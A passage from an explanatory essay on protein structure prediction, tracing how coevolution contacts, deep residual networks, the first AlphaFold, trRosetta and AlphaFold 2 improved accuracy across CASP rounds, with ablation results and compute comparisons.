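Contacts with a precision of 27% were not much use for building models either. Kinch, Li and colleagues, in *Assessment of CASP11 contact-assisted predictions*, found relatively poor results overall when teams received predicted contacts, but significantly better models for most targets when they received correct ones. One spectacular exception was T0806, a protein from a large family, for which David Baker's group combined GREMLIN contacts with Rosetta. Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, call the model extremely accurate and note that standard fold-recognition methods had failed on this protein.

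By CASP12, contacts were clearly improving the models. Schaarschmidt and colleagues ran Rosetta on 14 free-modelling targets, with and without the contacts that teams had submitted. Without contacts, the best model Rosetta generated for any target had a GDT_TS of 63, but the best of its five top-ranked models scored only 45. With contacts, both figures were 70. The contacts therefore helped with both of Rosetta's old weaknesses, generating good models and ranking them highly. Even so, half the targets never scored above 30.

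### Better statistics or more sequences?

The assessors credited the jump at CASP12 to better coevolution methods combined with machine learning, and to the growth of sequence databases. They found that the logarithm of alignment depth (effective sequences divided by length) accounted for 56% of the variation in precision between targets. This figure shows how much related sequences matter, but not how much of the improvement since CASP11 came from larger databases.

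Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, came closer to separating the causes. Their server's precision had risen from 27% to 43% between the two rounds, but they had also enlarged its neural network, so they ran the old version on the new targets. On the targets where both versions handled the alignment in the same way, the old one scored 43.6% and the new one 45.5%. They concluded that all their changes to the method added no more than about 5 percentage points, and they attributed 13 points of the improvement to the choice of targets and the number of available sequences.

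Luck may account for part of the 13-point rise, so it doesn't show that larger databases were the main cause. The median effective number of sequences was almost unchanged between the rounds, going from 44 to 42, but six free-modelling domains in CASP12 had more than 500 effective sequences, compared with one in CASP11. Without those six, the server's precision falls to 35%, so they account for about half the rise. The databases may have grown for those families between the rounds, or the organisers may have happened to receive proteins from families that were already large. Buchan and Jones did not report also running both versions on the 2014 databases, which would have settled the question.

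Their conclusion that the CASP12 targets were easier also conflicts with the assessors, who described them as very similar to the CASP11 targets. Both could be right if the two sets of proteins were equally unlike known structures but the CASP12 set had more relatives. The result applies to only one server. The top CASP12 entrant, RaptorX-Contact, used a much deeper neural network, and its gains were of a different kind.

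How a program builds its alignment can matter as much as the size of the database. For one CASP12 protein, searching with the whole chain gave 5 effective sequences and a precision of 11% on the first domain. Searching with that domain alone, using the same database and network, raised these to 2,673 and 72%.

Marks and colleagues did the reverse experiment, keeping the statistics fixed and going back through 20 releases of Pfam, a database of protein families, covering 13 years. Models of the enzyme RNase H first came within 4 Å of the known structure in about 2009, when its family had reached 5,000 to 6,000 sequences. But models of the bacterial protein CheY were already within 3.3 Å using about 600 sequences from 1999, and those of Ras came within 4 Å using the 1,200 available in 2002. These figures are for the best of about 400 models, chosen by comparison with the known structure, so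 a blind prediction would have been worse. Still, some well-studied families had enough sequences a decade before there was a method that could use them.

After 2011, improvements in the statistics brought smaller gains. De Oliveira and colleagues compared eight programs on 3,458 proteins, using the same alignments for each program. They estimated that GREMLIN and CCMpred needed about 480 to 490 effective sequences for half of their top L predictions to be correct. MetaPSICOV, which uses a neural network and extra features, needed 418 to 451. That is roughly 10% fewer, but the reduction does little for a family with only 40 effective sequences.

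For proteins of unknown structure, the number of sequences was the tighter limit. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that only 291 of the 5,146 Pfam families without a known structure, about 6%, had enough sequences to predict contacts reliably. In *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information*, Baker's group ran Rosetta on 121 large families, and it converged on a structure for 58 of them. Experimenters later solved structures for proteins from six of these families, and all six closely resembled the models.

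Ovchinnikov and colleagues then looked for more sequences in metagenomes, which are collections of DNA taken directly from samples such as seawater or soil. They measured alignment depth by Nf, the number of sequence clusters at 80% identity divided by the square root of the protein's length. To find out how much depth they needed, they repeated their predictions for 27 proteins of known structure with parts of each alignment removed. They scored the models by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually indicates the correct fold above 0.5. An Nf of 16 was enough for the correct fold on average. An Nf of 64, or 640 clusters for a 100-residue protein, gave models about as good as those built from a template.

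With the ordinary database, fewer than 8% of the 5,211 families considered unsolved reached the threshold of 64. Adding metagenomes raised the share to 25%, or 1,297 families. Both counts used the same statistics, so this threefold increase is the cleanest measurement of what extra sequences contributed. It measures how many more proteins became feasible to predict, not how much CASP scores rose.

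The team produced models for 614 of those families, and 137 of these had folds not seen before in the PDB. By the time the paper went to press, experimenters had published structures from five of the 614 families, and all five were similar to the models. In a larger check on 81 recently solved domains, Rosetta converged on 42, and 38 of those had a TM-score above 0.6.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues expected most families to have enough sequences within several years, but progress was slower. Later, *Fueling ab initio folding with marine metagenomics enables structure and function predictions* added ocean samples to another large metagenome collection and found that only 1,249 of 5,721 unsolved families (22%) were above the same threshold. The family lists and databases differ between the two studies, so this is not evidence of a decline. Yang and Ning (2022), in *How much metagenome data is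 needed for protein structure prediction*, still counted a significant proportion of proteins as unsolved despite the large volume of metagenome data. Most of the sequences come from bacteria and other simple organisms, and some protein families may not have many members.

### How little compute this took

EVfold could fold a medium-sized protein in well under an hour on an ordinary laptop. In 2005, Rosetta had needed about 150 days of processor time for each of its small proteins. Even if processors became eight times faster between the two, EVfold used several hundred times less computing. The comparison favors EVfold a little, because Rosetta's best models were accurate to 1.5 Å, which EVfold never approached. Even with perfect contacts, EVfold's procedure could not reduce the error below about 2 Å.

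In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral argues that the field now relies too heavily on coevolution and calls the early methods "computationally really expensive". That description fits message passing, which took two days for 70 columns, much better than the mean-field version that replaced it. The larger expense was obtaining the sequences, which cheaper DNA sequencing made affordable.

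Teams that wanted more accurate models still combined contacts with a computationally heavy search. De Oliveira and colleagues used about ten years of processor time to make over three million models of 41 proteins. Ovchinnikov and colleagues used Rosetta@home to generate about 20,000 models for each of their 27 test proteins, roughly as many as Bradley's team had made for proteins of at most 88 residues. With contacts to narrow the search, Rosetta could now handle much larger structures. The group had earlier modeled cytochrome bd oxidase, a complex of three chains and 788 residues, and crystallographers who had only weak data used the model to finish solving the structure.

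## What did deep residual networks add in 2016 and 2018?

Coevolution programs analyse one protein family at a time and need hundreds of related sequences to work well. In 2016, researchers began passing the output of these programs to very deep neural networks trained on thousands of known structures to recognise the patterns in real contact maps. On average, the first such network more than doubled the precision of the coevolution scores it received as input. In 2018, DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted distances instead of contacts and won CASP13's free-modelling category by an unusually wide margin. An academic laboratory reached similar accuracy within about a year using less hardware, so DeepMind probably did not win because of its compute, although compute may have helped it find its design first.

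### Treating the contact map as an image

A contact map is a square grid with one cell for every pair of residues, much like a black-and-white image, and its contacts form patterns. For example, two neighboring strands that run in opposite directions produce a diagonal line of contacts. Suppose the coevolution scores are high for residues 10 and 50, 12 and 48, and 16 and 44, but low for 14 and 46. Anyone who knew the pattern would infer that 14 and 46 are also in contact, and would distrust an equally high score with no other contacts near it.

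Earlier programs made little use of such patterns. MetaPSICOV first scored each pair of residues separately, then adjusted the result with a second network that took in neighbouring pairs. The two stages were trained separately, so the second could not correct the first one's errors. Other groups had tried deeper networks in the early 2010s without beating MetaPSICOV. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, they fell short partly because their networks used only a small window of residues around each pair.

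Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago predicted the whole contact map at once, comparing the task to labelling every pixel of an image (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017, *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*). Their program, RaptorX-Contact, uses convolutional layers, each of which recalculates every cell of the map from a small block of cells around it. With 3×3 blocks, information travels one cell further per layer, so after 60 layers a prediction can draw on cells up to 60 positions away.

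Such deep stacks are hard to train because the training signal tends to fade on its way back through the layers. Wang and colleagues solved this with residual blocks, which had recently done very well in image-recognition contests:

Xₗ₊₁ = Xₗ + f(Xₗ)

Here Xₗ is the grid of numbers entering block l, and f is a short series of convolutions and simple nonlinear steps. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new grid. The training signal can pass directly back through the Xₗ term, and f can be close to zero in blocks where no correction is useful.

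The team had to adapt the image methods to proteins. A contact map can't be rescaled to a standard size, so the network had to accept proteins of any length. Fewer than 2% of residue pairs touch, so a network could be right 98% of the time by never predicting a contact. The team gave the true contacts extra weight during training to prevent this.

### RaptorX-Contact and the older programs

RaptorX-Contact has two residual networks. The first, with six layers, runs along the sequence and uses the alignment's amino acid profile and predictions of the helices, the strands and which residues water can reach. The second, with about 60 layers, works on the grid of residue pairs. It combines the first network's output with CCMpred's coevolution scores, mutual information and a table of how readily different amino acids touch. The team trained seven versions on samples of about 6,000 proteins from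 a set of 6,767 and averaged their predictions. No training protein shared more than 25% of its sequence with a test protein.

Wang and colleagues compared the programs on four sets of proteins. The table gives the precision of the top L long-range contacts, a harder test than the usual top L/5 because it includes many lower-ranked pairs. CAMEO is a weekly automated contest for prediction servers.

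| Test proteins | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | RaptorX-Contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 Pfam families | 45% | 58% | 74% |
| 105 CASP11 targets | 23% | 35% | 55% |
| 76 hard CAMEO targets | 15% | 25% | 42% |
| 398 membrane proteins | 21% | 30% | 47% |

The better contacts also produced better structures. The team excluded the Pfam set and fed each program's contacts for the remaining 579 proteins into the same simple folding procedure, which had no energy function. The resulting structures had a TM-score above 0.6 for 203 proteins with RaptorX-Contact, 79 with MetaPSICOV and 62 with CCMpred.

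All three programs worked from the same kind of alignments, and RaptorX-Contact took CCMpred's scores as an input. Most of its lead over CCMpred therefore came from what a network trained on known structures could add to coevolution data. A small part came from averaging predictions from four alignments per protein, which added 1 to 2%.

The lead over MetaPSICOV is a closer test of network design, because both programs learned from known structures and RaptorX-Contact used only some of MetaPSICOV's input features. But Wang and colleagues ran MetaPSICOV as published, so the two programs also differed in their training proteins. In tests of their own network, a 9-layer version was about 10 percentage points less precise on the top L/10 contacts than the 60-layer version, and a 30-layer version was about 3 points less precise. On the CASP11 targets, RaptorX-Contact led MetaPSICOV by 21 points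 on the same measure, so depth may account for about half of that lead.

Depth is partly a matter of compute, since a 60-layer network does several times as much arithmetic as a 9-layer one. But an earlier network, CMAPpro, had stopped improving at about 10 layers. Residual blocks made the extra arithmetic useful, and the amount was still modest. The team stayed below 100 layers because they were limited to the 12 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics card (GPU).

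Coevolution remained essential. Without CCMpred's scores, precision on the top L/10 contacts fell by about 15 points for ordinary soluble proteins and by more for membrane proteins. But a useful prediction now needed fewer sequences, so the better method partly substituted for data. Among the CASP11 proteins with at most 500 effective sequences, RaptorX-Contact's models had an average TM-score of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for MetaPSICOV's and 0.24 for CCMpred's.

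Wang and colleagues had good evidence that their network did more than copy the known structures it was trained on. Removing all the membrane proteins from the training set hardly changed its results on membrane proteins, although they look quite different from soluble proteins. Models built by using the training proteins as templates had an average TM-score of only 0.15 on the membrane set, compared with 0.49 for models built from the predicted contacts. One CAMEO target had a relative in the PDB with 35% sequence identity but a different shape. The other servers gave wrong predictions, apparently because they copied the relative, while RaptorX-Contact predicted the correct fold with only about 65 effective sequences.

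The program was unfinished during CASP12 in the summer of 2016. It ranked first in contact prediction on free-modelling targets, but only about 8% ahead of the next server, which also used a deep network. The complete version entered CAMEO that September, and over the next two months it produced a model with a TM-score above 0.5 for 28 of 41 hard targets.

### How the first AlphaFold worked

A contact map marks two residues as not in contact whether they are 9 Å or 40 Å apart. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that their network could predict distances instead, and Xu (2018) did this in *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* concludes that DeepMind and Xu probably had the idea independently.

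DeepMind also changed what happened after the prediction. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe the system, which works as follows:

1. **Alignment features.** The program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target and fits a Potts model to the alignment. As well as a single coupling score for each pair, like CCMpred's, the network receives all 484 raw values.
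2. **A very deep network.** The features pass through 220 residual blocks. These use dilated convolutions, which read cells that are spaced apart. With a spacing of eight, a 3×3 filter spans a 17×17 area while reading only nine cells. The network handles one 64×64 region of the map at a time, and the program averages many overlapping regions. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts the network's size at 21 million parameters.
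3. **Distograms and torsion angles.** For each pair of residues, the network divides the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 equal bins and gives each a probability. The complete set of these distributions is the distogram. A wide distribution means that the network is unsure of the distance. A similar network predicts the two torsion angles that set the direction of the backbone at each residue.
4. **A smooth potential.** The program turns the probabilities into an energy-like score for any shape of the chain, with low values for shapes that fit the predictions. It adds a score for the torsion angles and a term from Rosetta that keeps atoms from overlapping.
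5. **Gradient descent.** Starting from angles drawn from the predicted distributions, the program works out how turning each angle would change the score, then adjusts all of them together. After a few hundred steps, the shape settles into a local minimum.
6. **Restarts.** The program repeats the descent from new starting angles, mostly by disturbing the best shapes found so far, and keeps the shape with the lowest score. Rosetta then adds the side chains.

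The distance part of the score in step 4 is

V = −Σ [ln P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) − ln P(dᵢⱼ | length)]

summed over all pairs of residues. The second probability comes from a smaller network that knows the protein's length but not its sequence. It corrects for distances that are common in any protein of that size. Suppose a trial shape puts two residues at a distance that the main network considers 30% likely and the smaller one 2% likely. The pair then contributes −ln(0.30/0.02), or about −2.7. At a distance with probabilities of 1% and 5%, it would contribute about +1.6, and the descent would tend to move the residues away from that distance.

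Rosetta used one rugged energy function for all proteins, whereas AlphaFold builds a much smoother landscape for each protein, with its lowest point usually near the right fold. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* points out that this landscape depends entirely on the alignment, so it is not a physical energy in the usual sense. A researcher could learn little from it about how the chain folds, but it makes the final structure far easier to find. DeepMind ran 5,000 descents per protein for CASP13, but later tests showed that the results stopped improving after a few hundred.

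### The CASP13 results

AlphaFold's lead was large. Of the 43 free-modelling and borderline free-modelling domains, it predicted 24 with a TM-score of at least 0.7, compared with 14 for the next best method. On the 31 pure free-modelling domains, its summed z-score was 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the second-placed group. When groups were ranked by the best of their five models, AlphaFold also came first on targets that had templates, although it used none.

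AlphaFold did not lead on every target. On T0950, a large free-modelling target, its TM-score was 0.43, while one of Xu's servers reached 0.56. Senior and colleagues also warned that free-modelling predictions were still less accurate than template-based ones and not reliable enough for detailed work on hard structures.

*AlphaFold @ CASP13* estimates that the second-placed group, Zhang's, improved on CASP12 by about as much as the field had improved per round since CASP10, and that AlphaFold improved on Zhang's group by nearly the same amount. The top three groups all used deep residual networks with coevolution features. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) also added deep convolutional networks to their system, MULTICOM.

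MetaPSICOV's results help separate the effect of the new networks from that of larger sequence databases. Its server achieved 27% precision on the top L/5 contacts at CASP11, and the program scored 25% when the CASP13 organisers ran it on the new free-modelling targets. RaptorX-Contact scored 70%. The CASP11 and CASP13 targets were different, and the two programs may have used different alignments, but a gap of 45 points is far too large for larger databases to be the main explanation. Most of it must have come from the new networks.

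### Which parts of AlphaFold mattered?

Predicting distances instead of contacts clearly helped. On 37 free-modelling targets from CASP12, Xu's newer distance-based system beat his contact-based one by about 0.1 in TM-score, with the same input features and training proteins. However, when Senior and colleagues merged neighbouring bins among AlphaFold's 64 distance bins, accuracy suffered only when fewer than six were left. The network had still trained on the finer bins, so this test can't show how much they helped it learn.

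Removing the distance term lowered the average TM-score on DeepMind's own test proteins from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing the torsion term, the overlap term or the correction for protein length made only a small difference. *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, written before these tests came out, had described the effect of the length correction as large.

AlphaFold's network was much deeper than RaptorX-Contact's, but this seems to have made little difference to the accuracy of its contact predictions. On F1, which combines precision with the share of true contacts found, AlphaFold scored 0.419 on the top L long-range contacts and RaptorX-Contact scored 0.411. AlphaFold therefore probably outperformed Xu's system mostly because of how it turned predictions into a structure. Xu's program discarded much of the information in each distance distribution by reducing it to simple limits before folding the chain.

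An experiment by David Baker's laboratory and Nankai University supports this explanation. In *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (2020), Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues took the RaptorX server's predicted distances for the CASP13 targets and folded the proteins with their own Rosetta procedure. The average TM-score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 without any change to the network.

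**Data augmentation.** DeepMind trained its network on 29,427 protein domains, using random 64×64 crops that could turn one protein into thousands of training examples. The team also added noise to the atomic coordinates and calculated the alignment features from random halves of each alignment, which prepared the network for families with few sequences. Senior and colleagues credit these steps with preventing the network from memorising its training data, but they did not measure each one's effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that a similar method, training on random subsets of each alignment, raised their network's contact precision by 1.7 percentage points.

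*AlphaFold @ CASP13* guesses that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from careful engineering of the network. It adds that academic groups should be able to catch up fairly quickly if this is right.

### Was DeepMind's compute decisive?

Training one of AlphaFold's distance networks took about five days on eight GPUs, or 40 GPU-days. The final system averaged four such networks. If all four took equally long, training them took about 160 GPU-days, or about three weeks for a laboratory with eight suitable GPUs. Estimates of the total in FLOP are disputed.

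Yang and colleagues' system, trRosetta, used less compute than AlphaFold. It averages five networks, each of which took about nine days to train on one GPU, for a total of about 45 GPU-days. The comparison is rough because the GPUs may not have been equally fast, but Du (2021) also describes trRosetta as needing fewer computing resources.

The main new idea in trRosetta was to predict orientations as well as distances. Two residues a given distance apart can face different ways, so the network also predicts angles that, together with the distance, fix the position of one residue's backbone relative to the other's. Rosetta then minimises a potential built from these predictions. It makes 150 coarse models per protein and refines 50 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands in Rosetta's 2005 tests.

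Yang and colleagues tested several versions on the 31 free-modelling targets of CASP13:

| System | Average TM-score |
| --- | --- |
| Zhang-Server, the best automatic server at CASP13 | 0.491 |
| trRosetta, basic network, distances only | 0.537 |
| AlphaFold at CASP13 | 0.587 |
| trRosetta, full network, distances only | 0.592 |
| trRosetta, full network, distances and orientations | 0.625 |

Contact precision rose by 7.6 percentage points over the basic network, mostly because of changes other than enlarging the network. Choosing the best of several alignments for each protein contributed 3.1 points and learning orientations contributed 2.2, while increasing the network from 36 to 61 residual blocks contributed only 0.6.

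trRosetta's lead over AlphaFold is less certain than the table suggests. Its developers already had the CASP13 structures when they tested it, although they left them out of the training set. They also used newer sequence databases, including metagenomes, and warned that they might be overestimating their advantage for this reason. *A comprehensive review and comparison of existing computational methods* cites a separate test on CASP13 proteins in which AlphaFold's contacts were more accurate than trRosetta's. It is safer to conclude that trRosetta roughly matched AlphaFold. Even that is strong evidence that the compute in AlphaFold's final training run was not decisive.

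It is weaker evidence about how much compute DeepMind used to find the design. Yang and colleagues write that their laboratory had relatively little expertise in deep learning but had "the benefit of their experience", referring to the leading groups at CASP13. Yang's laboratory could copy the use of distances and a smooth potential without repeating the earlier failed experiments.

Xu's work is more informative on this point because he did not have AlphaFold to copy. He arrived at distance prediction with academic resources, and his system could fold proteins on a personal computer. Compute more plausibly helped DeepMind's team find gradient descent on a smooth potential, since they came to it only after trying more complicated methods.

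## What in AlphaFold 2's design made it so much more accurate?

After CASP13, DeepMind dropped most of the first AlphaFold's design, including the separate search for a shape that fitted the predicted distances. In AlphaFold 2, a single network predicts atomic coordinates from the alignment, and training adjusts every layer in response to errors in those coordinates. No single idea explains the improvement, because the ideas overlapped. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) removed the main components one at a time, and most removals reduced accuracy only slightly, but removing two components that did similar work reduced it greatly.

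### The CASP14 results

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets for AlphaFold 2, up from 68.5 for the first AlphaFold two years earlier. On free-modelling targets, the median rose from 58.9 to 87.0. The organisers rated the targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, according to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s.

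Over the best-fitting 95% of residues, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. Lupas and colleagues report that on the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the second-best models scored below 60, meaning those models got little more than the topology right.

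According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, the runner-up was David Baker's group, with a summed z-score of 92.1 compared with AlphaFold 2's 244.0. Baker's group used trRosetta for its entries, so the gap is roughly the difference between the best residual networks and the new design. Private data can't explain much of the gap, because DeepMind publicly released BFD, the unusually large sequence database it had built, and several other CASP teams used it.

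AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, whereas the network was trained to predict single chains, and the experimental structures of the other two came from NMR. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside CASP. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, even though they scored whole chains instead of separate domains.

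### Two arrays instead of coevolution scores

Jumper (2024) recalls in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* that the DeepMind team first worked on predicting structures without evolutionary information from alignments, to learn how to build physics into a network. The final design combines physics with evolutionary information.

One of the hardest CASP14 targets was ORF8, a 106-residue protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 first searches sequence databases for related sequences and the PDB for up to four known structures to use as templates. It then sets up two arrays of numbers and revises them until they contain enough information to place the atoms.

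The MSA representation has the same rows and columns as the alignment. The pair representation has a cell for every ordered pair of residues, so ORF8 needs 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells. Each cell in either array holds a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. A pair cell starts with the identities of its two residues, their separation along the chain and the geometry of any template. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) points out that the cell contains no coevolution data yet.

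The first AlphaFold and its rivals reduced the alignment to coevolution statistics. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences themselves, and *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* suggests why this might help. Coevolution statistics describe two positions at a time, so they miss patterns that involve three or more. A network that works on the sequences can also learn to give little weight to sequences that don't belong in the alignment, or to use different ones for different parts of the protein.

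### The Evoformer

Both arrays pass through 48 blocks of a network called the Evoformer. Each block updates the alignment, uses the alignment to update the pairs, and then updates the pairs from one another.

Many of these updates use attention, a technique from machine translation in which each cell takes in a weighted average of information from other cells. The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every cell, all of them short lists of numbers. The weight that cell i gives to cell j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

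αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d + bᵢₘ)

Here d is the length of the query and b is an optional bias. Cell i then receives the values of all the cells, each multiplied by its weight. If the matching scores of three cells are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a bias of 2 to the third score raises that cell's weight to 42%. Unlike a convolution, attention can connect any two cells in one step.

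Row attention passes information between the positions of a single sequence. The pair representation biases this attention, so if the cell for residues 10 and 40 already suggests a contact, those two positions can exchange more information. Column attention compares the amino acids at the same position across related sequences. A small network called a transition layer then processes each cell of the alignment separately.

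The outer product mean carries information from the alignment to the pairs. In the notation of Quinn, in *Predicting and designing proteins (3)*, the update to pair (i, j) is

Δzᵢⱼ = W[(1/N) Σₛ aₛᵢ ⊗ bₛⱼ]

where aₛᵢ and bₛⱼ are learned features of sequence s at the two positions, N is the number of sequences and W is a learned matrix. The symbol ⊗ means that every feature in one list multiplies every feature in the other. Suppose there is only one feature, equal to 1 or −1, as in the invented family used earlier to explain coevolution. Positions A and B match in 90% of sequences, so their products average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is exactly their covariance. AlphaFold 2 can therefore compute the same kind of statistic as a coevolution program, but it learns which features to correlate, and it repeats the calculation in every block as the features improve.

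The next updates use only the pairs, and they reflect the triangle inequality. If residues 10 and 40 are 8 Å apart and residues 40 and 90 are 10 Å apart, then residues 10 and 90 must be between 2 and 18 Å apart. A network that predicts each distance separately might still give 30 Å for the last pair. Older programs left such contradictions for the folding step to resolve.

AlphaFold 2 instead updates each pair using every triangle that contains it. Leaving out some details, the triangle multiplicative update is

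Δzᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ ⊙ W[Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ]

where a and b are features of the triangle's other two sides, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and g is a learned gate that controls how much of the update gets through. For ORF8, the sums run over 106³, or about 1.2 million, combinations of three residues. Triangle attention works towards the same end. Pair (i, j) takes in information from the pairs (i, k), with a bias from the third side (j, k).

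Both operations bring together the cells that constrain one another, but neither forces the distances to obey the triangle inequality. The network learns from examples how to make the distances consistent. DeepMind developed the multiplicative update as a replacement for triangle attention that needs less computation. Networks with only one of the two operations were highly accurate, but networks with both were more accurate.

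### Placing the atoms

The structure module turns the finished arrays into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid piece, and all the pieces start with the same position and orientation. The module does not require neighbouring residues to stay joined while it moves them, so it can correct one part of the protein without swinging the rest of the chain round. In Rosetta, every change of angle swung the rest of the chain.

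The module decides how to move the frames with invariant point attention (IPA). Each residue has the usual query and key, plus several query points and key points in space, which the network defines relative to that residue's own frame. The matching score for residues i and j is approximately

qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + bᵢⱼ − (γ/2) Σₚ |Tᵢqᵢ⁽ᵖ⁾ − Tⱼkⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾|²

where b comes from the pair representation, γ is a learned constant, and T converts a point from the residue's own frame into shared coordinates. The last term lowers the score when the points lie far apart, so residues mostly exchange information with their neighbours in space. Turning the whole protein changes none of these distances and so none of the attention weights. If the starting frames are rotated, the predicted structure rotates with them, a property known as equivariance. Without it, a network might have to learn the same arrangement of residues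 in many orientations.

The module applies the same IPA layer eight times and adjusts every frame each time. It also predicts the side-chain angles. A conventional force field then corrects bond lengths and clashes, but this does not make the models more accurate.

AlphaFold 2 feeds its prediction back into the Evoformer and runs the whole network again, repeating this three times for a total of four passes. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. To see how a structure develops, they trained separate structure modules to produce a prediction after each of the 192 Evoformer blocks in the four passes. The prediction for LmrP, a 408-residue target, was close to its final shape within the first few blocks. The prediction for ORF8 changed shape several times and settled only near the end of the four passes.

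In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi suggests that a deep alignment gives the network the structure almost at once, while a shallow one leaves more of the work to later stages, which may apply general knowledge of how proteins fold. Consistent with this, AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 effective sequences, but having more than about 100 brought only small gains. Earlier coevolution programs had needed nearly 500 just to get half of their top contacts right.

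### Training on the final structure

The main training objective is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). For each residue i, the program lays the predicted frame over the experimental one and measures how far every atom j is from its correct place:

eᵢⱼ = |Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − (Tᵢ*)⁻¹xⱼ*|

The x's are atomic positions, and the asterisks mark experimental values. FAPE is the average of these errors over all frames and atoms, with large errors capped. Suppose a predicted structure has two equal halves, each perfect on its own, but one is far out of place relative to the other. Measured from any frame, atoms in the same half have no error and atoms in the other half have the maximum error. If the cap is 10 Å, the average is 5 Å, however far apart the halves are. The loss therefore still rewards the network for each correct half. FAPE also penalises mirror images, which EVfold had to filter out afterwards.

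Every step in AlphaFold 2 from the alignment to the coordinates is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any parameter would affect the final error. The first AlphaFold could not use errors in the final structure to correct the network that had predicted the distances.

The network also trains on several side tasks. It predicts a distogram from the pair representation, estimates its own accuracy at each residue, and restores amino acids that have been hidden or changed in the alignment. This last task resembles the training of the language model BERT, and it encourages the network to find relationships between positions without a fixed formula for correlation.

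Known structures alone were enough to train AlphaFold 2 to high accuracy. DeepMind then got more out of the sequence databases through self-distillation:

1. The team trained a first network as described above.
2. This network predicted structures for 355,993 varied sequences, and the team kept the confident predictions.
3. A second network with the same design trained from scratch. It drew 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.
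4. The second network received only part of each alignment and a cropped piece of each longer protein, so it had to match the first network's predictions with less information.

Without the fourth step, the second network might have learned to do little more than copy the first. Self-distillation turns sequences without known structures into training examples, but it requires training the network twice.

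### Removing one part at a time

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations by training versions of the network without particular components and comparing them with the average of three baseline networks. They tested the networks on 87 CASP14 domains, scored by GDT, and on 2,261 recent PDB chains with little or no template coverage, scored by lDDT, which compares local distances in the predicted and experimental structures without superimposing them. The baseline did not include self-distillation, so the effect of adding it appears as a gain over the baseline.

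| Change to the network | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Self-distillation added | Considerable gain |
| No templates | Very small loss |
| Amino acid pair frequencies instead of the raw alignment | Small loss |
| Simple projection instead of IPA | Small loss |
| No masked-alignment task | Modest loss overall, substantial for shallow alignments |
| No recycling | Noticeable loss, though readings differ |
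| Ordinary attention instead of triangle updates, pair biases and gates | Larger loss |
| Coordinate errors no longer train the Evoformer | Larger loss |
| Neither IPA nor recycling | Largest loss |

Templates could not help much in these tests, because the PDB set excluded proteins with good templates and CASP favours unusual proteins. Hayduk estimates that templates add a point or two for proteins with deep alignments and a little more for the rest.

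The result for raw alignments is more surprising because, before DeepMind published the method, AlQuraishi had ranked them as probably the most important change. But the version without them still received the pair frequencies, the only input a coevolution program uses, and had the rest of the new network to interpret them. The masked-alignment task mattered most for proteins with few relatives. According to *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, the benefit disappeared when there was only one sequence, which leaves nothing to compare.

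The triangle result is hard to interpret because the experiment removed triangles, biases and gates at once. It shows that some combination of the three was valuable, but not how much the triangles contributed. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, kept triangle operations on the pairs, so DeepMind evidently still found them useful.

The best test of end-to-end training was to stop the coordinate errors from reaching the Evoformer during training. The Evoformer could still learn from the distogram and the masked alignment, much as the first AlphaFold's network had learned from distances alone. Accuracy fell, which suggests that training on the final structure improved the earlier layers too.

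Equivariance had attracted the most interest before publication. Jumper later estimated that it accounted for roughly 2.5 of the 30 or so GDT points separating AlphaFold 2 from the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi was shocked that removing invariant point attention (IPA), the network's equivariant component, reduced accuracy so little. Without IPA, the network calculates each residue's position directly from a list of numbers for that residue, without any processing in three dimensions.

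One essayist concluded that invariant point attention (IPA) and recycling can largely replace each other. Both refine a rough structure, IPA by applying one small layer eight times and recycling by running the 48 Evoformer blocks again. He thought that removing recycling alone, like removing IPA alone, left accuracy almost unchanged. A reader of his essay objected that lDDT, a measure of local accuracy, had fallen a lot without recycling, and Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". The objection seems right, but it does not affect his main point, because removing both was far worse than removing either.

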